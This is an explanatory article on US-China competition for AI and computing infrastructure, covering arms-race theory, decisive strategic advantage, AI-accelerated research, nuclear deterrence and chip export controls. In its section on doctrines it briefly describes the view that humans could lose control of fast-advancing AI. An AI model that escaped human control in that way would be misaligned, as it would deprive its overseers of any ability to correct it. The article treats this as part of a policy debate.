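# Competition for control of AI and computing infrastructure as a cause of great-power arms races

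## The argument and its background

The United States and China both treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic and military power, and most of the companies that build the strongest AI systems are American or Chinese. Some researchers in AI safety and international relations expect this competition to become an arms race, and some of them think the arms race could end in war. They worry more about artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about current AI products. AGI is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people.

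Specialists disagree about how close AGI is, partly because they define it differently. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains very different forecasts based on different definitions. Sarah Kreps assumed that a system able to reason and plan on its own across many domains was 15 to 30 years away. Miles Brundage, who thinks the term AGI is too vague to be very useful, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that accepts Brundage's forecast has more reason to hurry than one that accepts Kreps's.

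Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this literature, it usually arises through self-improvement, in which an AGI that can do AI research builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In official language, the term doesn't reliably refer to AI of this kind, because the White House now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House says the American and Chinese presidents agreed on this change in September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

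Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. According to Brundage, it matters so much because developers found over the past decade that large neural networks, given enough data and computing power, outperform systems built on hand-coded human knowledge. Much of a modern system's capability therefore depends on hardware that somebody has to manufacture, house and supply with electricity. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs.

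### Seven steps from AGI to conflict

The reasoning that leads from these ideas to a warning of war has seven steps, and different authors supply different parts of it.

1. AGI would bring great economic and military power to whoever controls it.
2. Building and running AGI takes very large amounts of compute, so control over chips and data centres is a way to get that power, or to keep it from others.
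3. Each state or company with a chance of leading therefore tries to lead, for the gains and for fear of what a rival would do with them.
4. Each also has reason to present its effort as good for everybody, whether or not it is, since an openly selfish bid for dominance would provoke resistance.
5. Rivals cannot check such a claim, and they discount it.
6. So each speeds up because the others do.
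7. A side that expects to lose may use force before the leader is out of reach. The race can therefore end in conflict unless the rivals find a way to coordinate.

Even if step 1 is false, the rest of the argument could still hold as long as leaders believe step 1. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AGI, regardless of what the technology can do.

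The race could begin without promises of benevolence (steps 4 and 5), but they matter because a promise that nobody believes cannot stop it. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, describes a developer who assures others that its AI is safe and will benefit all of humanity. The developer would struggle to prove this technically, and some people would disagree with its idea of a benefit. The closer it came to AGI, the stronger the others' incentive to prevent it from using the system. Such assurances can be sincere. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. China would see the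 United States building the same lead whether or not it really intended to put safety first.

Step 6 rests on the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard form in 1978. Suppose one government backs a huge data centre because it is afraid of falling behind. Its rival cannot tell whether the centre will be used to design medicines or cyberweapons, so it assumes the worst and builds its own. The first government then takes the new centre as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither government wants a fight. Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse than nuclear weapons did, because missiles can be seen and counted, while progress in AI is contained in datasets and private code.

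A rival's loss of security does harm if the response to it leaves both sides poorer and no safer, or in more danger than before. The loss is not bad in itself, and may even deter an attack. Step 6 also assumes that an actor gains by going faster. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts this even for a purely selfish actor. Whether she is right depends on the payoffs in the models of racing.

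### An early statement of the argument

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) set out most of these steps in *Beyond MAD?*, when they thought AGI might still be decades away. MAD is mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without suffering ruin in return. The paper distinguishes the race between militaries to develop autonomous weapons and other narrow systems from the race between rival programmes to build the first AGI, and focuses on the second. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected nuclear deterrence to be inadequate for that race because AGI would give a belligerent state other ways to cripple an enemy. It could work out how best to wreck the enemy's economy, for instance, or spread code that takes over power grids and communications. They give little support for this claim, and a state that could trace such an attack might still threaten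 nuclear retaliation.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy sorted the possible builders of AGI into states, companies and rogue actors. For states, they imagined an "oracle", an AGI that can only give advice. It would examine every option in a dispute, draw on all past cases and brief the country's leader. If the country stood to gain from better international cooperation, the advice would probably help everyone. If it preferred disproportionate influence, the oracle would give it an advantage that might be incalculable. They thought the second case was more likely, given the nationalism they saw in many countries' elections, and they expected several states to seek the advantage at once. They wrote that the outcome would be catastrophic unless coordination between states improved enough to keep the balance of power stable.

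Companies want AGI for commercial reasons, "whilst ostensibly impacting the world positively", and the value of being first tempts some of them to compromise on safety. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy compare this to the Challenger space shuttle, where NASA's managers and engineers judged the risk differently. They describe rogue actors as individuals or small groups with malicious aims or no interest in precautions, and have in mind something like the WannaCry ransomware of 2017, with an AGI in place of the malware.

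Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's scenario of a rogue builder has held up least well. They conceded that a small group might lack the resources, but thought it unwise to count on that. Frontier development has since come to depend on amounts of compute that, as Brundage points out, outsiders can identify and track. A small group today is much more likely to steal or download a powerful model than to train one. The analysis of companies has held up better. Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do.

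Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a remedy inspired by the International Space Station. States would sign a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" and build a single AGI together under a United Nations agency. Failing that, a global watchdog would monitor AGI programmes and have the authority to shut down unlawful ones. They judged the joint project easier to achieve because they thought it simpler to gather people to build something than to set up a body that forbids it. The paper does not explain how likely the catastrophe is. It goes from several states wanting an advantage to disaster in a couple of sentences, and it relies on an earlier mathematical model for the effect of racing on safety.

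In late 2026 the states that matter most are the United States under Donald Trump and China under Xi Jinping. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta are among the leading American developers, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are among the leading Chinese ones. Nvidia designs the most important chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and agreed to open a channel on AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They still disagree about chips and export controls, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. Observers disagree about how far, if at all, China is aiming at AGI.

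### Whether the competition is an arms race

Broadly, an arms race is a build-up in which each rival expands its capabilities because the other does. Many scholars of war use a stricter definition. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applies Michael Wallace's 1979 test, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25. Classic cases include the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

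Military AI fails this test on spending. An outside estimate for 2020 put AI research and development at $5 billion of an American defence budget of over $700 billion, or about 0.7 percent. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. These figures support Scharre, but they also show a weakness in the test. If AI takes 1 percent of the budget, the Pentagon could double its AI spending and total outlays would rise by only 1 percent, so a fierce military race in software could go on for years without coming near Wallace's threshold. Most of the money in AI is private. Scharre replies that counting it would make the sums larger but the word "arms" less apt, since most of it does not go into weapons.

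A more basic objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Heather Roff (2019) argued in *The frame problem* that "arms race" misrepresents what countries are doing, because AI is often one component in a larger system. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, object that the preoccupation with who is winning leaves basic questions unasked.

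Much of the evidence fits a commercial race or a technology race better than an arms race. In a commercial race, firms compete for revenue and market share. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes AI competition largely in those terms, as driven by profit and led by companies that are not building weapons. In a technology race, countries compete to develop a technology and use it across their economies. Both kinds of race can harm the loser, even when the technology is not a weapon. In 1790, Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China produced about a third. By 1900, after Europe had industrialised first with steam engines and textile mills, Europe's share was 62 percent, China's was six percent and India's was under two percent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

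Commercial AI systems also get put to military use. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems on the ground that "speed wins". Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND volume, argue that civilian and military AI are so similar and intermixed that a state can hide one behind the other. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to code and data that no government or company wants to reveal. The general-purpose objection is thus a good reason to be careful with the phrase "arms race", but it is little reason to worry less about the security dilemma, which gets worse when a rival cannot tell what a data centre is for.

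The word "race" is also imprecise. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, RAND, July 2026) divides national competition in AI into five separate contests. It builds on the division in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (Kahl and Mitre, 2025), which also assessed how the United States was doing in each contest.

| Contest | American position according to Kahl and Mitre |
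|---|---|
| Developing AGI | Narrow lead, with the top Chinese models only months behind |
| Using AI in the military and intelligence services | Slow procurement and late access to new models; China is better placed to turn commercial technology to military use |
| Adopting AI across the economy | Strong in software, behind China in manufacturing and industrial robots |
| Supplying the chips, data centres and standards that other countries rely on | Focused on wealthy partners, which leaves China an opening in developing countries |
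| Avoiding a race to the bottom on safety | Both countries tempted to cut corners |

Only the military contest resembles a traditional arms race, and in the last of these contests both countries do better by holding back. A country can lead in one contest and trail in another, so saying that America or China is "winning" means little without specifying which contest.

The seven-step argument mainly concerns the first contest, since it treats AGI as a prize for whoever arrives first. Jackson doubts that the prize would come all at once. Even if there is a recognisable finish line, the winner would only begin to benefit there and would suffer accidents and disruption along the way, so a slower country with fewer accidents might overtake it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state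 would have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would not work. The opposing possibility is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

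## Why a lead in AI might be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the debate with *Superintelligence* (2014). A project that used such an advantage to suppress every rival would create what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

For Bostrom, the outcome depends on how long the lead is compared with the takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it side by side and none gets far ahead. A takeoff of months or years could go either way. Bostrom thought a quick one plausible because of a simple relation:

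rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the research, the effort grows only as fast as a company can hire and equip them. Once the system does most of the research itself, the effort grows with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, that ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the added effort, and ability grows at a steady rate.

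Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI systems might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. He argued that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, even if they had nuclear weapons.

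Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, once AI does most AI research, the leader's progress depends mainly on how good its own AI is at research, so even a small lead keeps growing. Shortages of chips or energy could slow the leader down, but its AI might ease those too, for instance by designing faster chips. The leader could then use its AI to automate factories, disable an enemy's ability to retaliate by launching cyberattacks, coordinate huge drone swarms and build defences against nuclear missiles. With that superiority, it could stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, which would make its position permanent.

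The doctrine assumes that the leader can control the AI it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to progress just as fast but think humans will lose control of it, so that nobody wins. Supporters of a "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people now do without overturning the balance of power.

### A six-month lead in numbers

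METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a company six months behind is about 1.67 doublings behind, so the leader's model can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long. If the leader's model can finish 32-hour tasks, the follower's can finish 10-hour tasks. A year later both figures will have grown about tenfold, to 320 hours and 100 hours. The gap will have grown from 22 hours to 220, but the ratio and the six-month lag will be the same.

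The leader widens its lead only if it also grows faster than the follower. Suppose AI research assistants halve the leader's doubling time, to 1.8 months. The table gives the leader's task length as a multiple of the follower's.

| Scenario | Now | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 3.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| The follower speeds up equally, six months later | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |

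If the follower gets the same boost six months late, the ratio rises to 10 and stays there. The follower is still six months behind, but at the faster pace six months contain more doublings. A single speed-up therefore enlarges the lead but doesn't make it grow indefinitely. The lead keeps growing only if speed-ups continue and reach the leader first each time, or if the follower can't get them at all.

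The length of the tasks an AI can handle is also a poor measure of a state's power. A state whose AI can handle tasks ten times as long as its rival's might be able to defeat that rival, or might only be able to write software more cheaply.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

In the most detailed outside study of this feedback, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the company's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and credited AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as research assistants and remained in charge of the work.

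METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but warned that this number was very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also treated the staff's own estimates, which ran as high as a twelvefold gain in productivity, as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the published report. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A developer that has found a way to accelerate therefore has good reason to hide it,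 and outsiders have to rely largely on the developer's word for the size of the effect.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is a much bigger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on the compute available for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't increase. The result surprised the forecasters, who belong to the AI Futures Project, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at under 4 percent. All of them now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's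 No Time*, thinks this somewhat less likely than not.

OpenAI's figures are more modest. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. They still have trouble planning experiments and judging research, and work that looks finished can need substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

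OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's own estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17 percent faster, a much smaller acceleration than Anthropic's near doubling. But the two comparisons start from different baselines. Epoch's period begins after the arrival of reasoning models, which seem to have caused an earlier acceleration. Epoch found that earlier acceleration in three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

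Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks give a misleading picture of AI research. At 80 percent reliability, agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks are more than 30 times as long. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of its acceleration. METR's finding on training compute only partly addresses their argument, since money also buys staff, data and experiments.

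Open-ended research seems to be even harder for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which a team centred at Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in credits and compute, and six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents came up with research directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. When criticised, they added caveats instead of changing course. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers.

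These results are compatible with a real speed-up. An assistant that people can't leave alone for twenty minutes may still save a laboratory a lot of time if they can spot its mistakes easily. But a laboratory that needs people to choose the ideas and catch the errors is still limited by those people, so Bostrom's relation does not yet apply in its explosive form. The leader also doesn't keep all of the benefit, because AI companies sell their models and their competitors' researchers can use them. The leader's private advantage lies in the models it hasn't released. These mattered a lot at Anthropic, since the speed-up METR described came from internal models the company had built over the previous six months.

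### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Even if the lead widens, the leader would still have to impose its will on countries that can destroy its cities. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the volume by Kreps and colleagues).

In earlier wars, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's population, so victory depended on soldiers, weapons and the economy behind them. Nuclear weapons removed that condition. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority in warheads hasn't persuaded it to give up its own. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers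 is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one, even if AGI has made the stronger one enormously rich.

For a lead in AI to be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would have to take away the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways of doing so with Rodriguez. The state could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, known as a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to make retaliation futile.

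An attacker planning a first strike would have to find the defender's submarines. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals that people miss, while underwater drones kept a permanent watch. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet relative to the sea around them that some have collided with each other. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could still be devastated by retaliation.

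Missiles on road-mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at sorting through them. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so a model could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available. AI might shrink the area to search and attack by orders of magnitude. But the countermeasures are cheap, and a defender can drape netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive faster, or move at night and under cloud.

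Fearon mainly doubts that a disarming strike would be reliable, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed together and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 37 percent of the time. Backups can improve those odds, but the attacker would still rely on untested estimates of how often each step fails. More intelligence helps only if the necessary information exists; for example, no AGI can know in advance which route a commander will choose by tossing a coin in private.

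Lalwani and Winter-Levy think cyberattacks on command networks are perhaps the most plausible route, since even a bunker 700 metres underground depends on digital links to the weapons. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems much more strictly from outside networks and combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. Any outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

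Missile defence would have to be nearly perfect. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Fearon answers that the attacker can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or release underwater drones near its ports. Drug traffickers get large volumes of contraband past determined authorities, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

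One can always object that a superintelligence would think of something nobody has foreseen. Fearon grants that no deterrent would survive if AGI could control the minds of generals and presidents. But if AGI could have any power consistent with physics, that would not be a reason to race, because no government, including one's own, could safely hold such power. This is a fair reply to people who use unlimited AGI as a reason to hurry, though it does not prove that a real AGI's powers would stay within the limits Fearon expects.

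Fearon's argument also covers only countries that nuclear weapons protect. Nine states have their own, and the others would have to rely on an ally's deterrent or go without. Even between nuclear powers, the country leading in AI might win disputes over territory that the other side does not consider vital. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region early on. Such advantages could matter a great deal without being decisive.

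A state with a decisive advantage also might not use it. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union in that time. According to Winter-Levy, they expected the public to reject such an attack and did not want to be seen as aggressors. The United States also failed to gain political control in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite its technological superiority.

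### How long a lead would last

An advantage is decisive only if it lasts long enough for its owner to use it. Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into military advantage with how quickly threatened states adapt. If the advantage arrives faster than states can adapt, one side will be exposed for periods of time, and a rapid takeoff would make those periods more dangerous. This is a weakness in the view that deterrence will hold, because decoys and new submarines protect a country only after it has built them.

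The leader's armed forces would also need time to test a new capability, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse the operation, all without provoking the rival to strike first. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. The largest military gains may therefore go to the state that reorganises its arms industry best, which depends more on politics than on AI. A six-month lead is short when armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology. Robot factories might speed up adoption, but a rival would probably notice such a large industrial build-up and have time to respond.

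Espionage could shorten the lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps even the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. At the current doubling time, a rival that stole a two-month-old model would be behind by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3.2 for a six-month lag. The rival could also use the model to speed up its own AI research, gaining part of the feedback that was supposed to widen the gap. It would still need chips to run many copies of the model, which is one reason the United States restricts chip exports.

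Open-weight models have a similar effect without theft. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. A follower can then start from the best published model instead of building from scratch. The further that model lags behind the best private ones, the less this helps, and developers can stop publishing at any time. A company that kept its strongest research model secret and safe from spies would have the best chance of the runaway lead that Aschenbrenner describes.

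Secrecy also makes it hard for rivals to tell whether such a lead exists. As Winter-Levy notes, other countries can see a missile shield or a network of ocean sensors under construction, but they may not notice that a state has become much better at analysing data it already collects. Governments have armed themselves against uncertain advantages before. American missile defences have never come close to being able to stop a full-scale Russian attack. Yet Fearon notes that Russian concern about them, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, long-range autonomous torpedo that missile shields cannot stop. A government that believes AGI will be decisive has a similar reason to race, even if Fearon is right that it won't be.

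## The contest over chips, data centres and energy

Algorithms and data are hard to keep from a rival. Researchers publish their methods and take them to new employers, and a thief can copy a finished model over a network, but only one owner at a time can have a chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than algorithms and data. Compute is detectable, since a large data centre needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and excludable, since a supplier can refuse to sell. Officials can also count chips and rate their performance, and a handful of companies dominate the supply chain.

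CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that American chip controls are really about advanced AI, not semiconductors. It reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 processors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if trends up to 2025 continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw nine gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Few countries could afford such a machine, and it would be hard to hide.

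A state with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by selecting training data more carefully, although a rival with many chips can do the same. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to this kind of selection.

### From a design to a data centre

An advanced AI chip passes through several countries before anyone can use it. The Blackwell chip, for example, starts with Nvidia, the American company that designs it. The chip combines two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Because Nvidia is subject to American export law, the US government can block the chip's sale.

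Chip factories need lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so the Dutch government can also block their export. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chipmaking tools, and the United States adjusted its own rules in 2023, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

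In Taiwan, TSMC makes the logic dies for almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan could halt exports of these dies, and China could halt them by blockading or attacking the island. The United States can also restrict whom TSMC supplies, because the company depends on American equipment. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei's chip unit after Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and in 2022 it suspended work for Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, as the South China Morning Post's *Latest US sanctions strike strong blow to China’s GPU champions* recounts.

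Most of the memory for AI chips comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Factories mount it next to the logic chip on a base with thousands of tiny wires, and other companies build the finished chips into servers. To run the servers, companies need a host country to allow a data centre and a utility to supply the power. China has leverage further up the supply chain because it dominates rare-earth processing and magnet production.

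Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a theory of such positions in *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), before the chip controls existed. They argued that global networks tend to route most of their traffic through a few hubs as they grow. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with institutions able to use that authority, can gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their case studies were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

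Chips fit this theory well. Washington can use the chokepoint effect to cut Huawei off from chips made even in a Taiwanese factory, and the panopticon effect by requiring sellers to identify their customers. Farrell and Newman also suggested that chokepoints could be overused, because the states they hurt look for ways around them. The United States and China are both exposed to disruptions of the semiconductor supply, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed.

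### Who has the compute

Customs records support the national shares that Foreign Affairs gives. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Most of the American share belongs to a few companies, and the US government can block some of their sales but doesn't own their data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

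Chinese figures are less certain. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats its data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because China reveals little about its infrastructure. Comparisons of individual sites still suggest an American lead, as the totals also do. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

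According to Epoch AI, worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. *US vs China*, an online dashboard that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude Chinese state funding, so they overstate the gap in total investment.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's sales exceed those of all previous years combined, so a country that can't buy chips for a year falls behind quickly, however many it had before.

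China's advantage is that it has spare electricity and builds data centres fast, but in 2026 the world is short of chips, and new chip factories take years to build. CNAS (2026) argues that this scarcity gives the United States more leverage. The scarcity also makes the contest closer to zero-sum, because countries are competing for the same limited supply. Cheap, plentiful power still helps China use weaker chips in larger numbers. Huawei links 384 of its processors across 16 racks into one system, while Nvidia's standard system has 72 in a single rack.

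### Controls and countermeasures

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking tools. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the communication limit and were still useful for AI. A year later BIS dropped the communication test, as The Straits Times' *How the US will cut off China from more AI chips* explained. It also limited performance density, to prevent anyone from assembling a forbidden chip from small permitted pieces, and extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment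 to the controls (Covington, 2024).

In 2025 China began to put pressure on the United States in return. In April Washington required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It relented in July, but then Beijing restricted imports of the same chip. On 29 September BIS announced its Affiliates Rule, which extended existing blacklists to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. On 9 October China announced restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, a chokepoint that could win a concession from the United States. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its October restrictions, as described in Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025).

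A larger concession followed on 8 December, when the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. McGuire opposes the decision in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for China. From 15 January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists conditions including a ban on military use, testing of every shipment by an American laboratory, and a cap on exported computing power at half the amount shipped to American customers. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that the United States was "essentially equipping its leading strategic competitor". Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips.

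On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 of its own technologies, 23 of which involve AI. It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. The AI entries cover models, agents, chip designs, large computing clusters and software that lets Nvidia and Huawei chips work on the same training run. The list is still a draft, but exporters must already register transfers of these technologies before making them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier case of such an interim requirement and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. On that reading, China is building what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, the ability to gather information, before a chokepoint, the ability to deny access.

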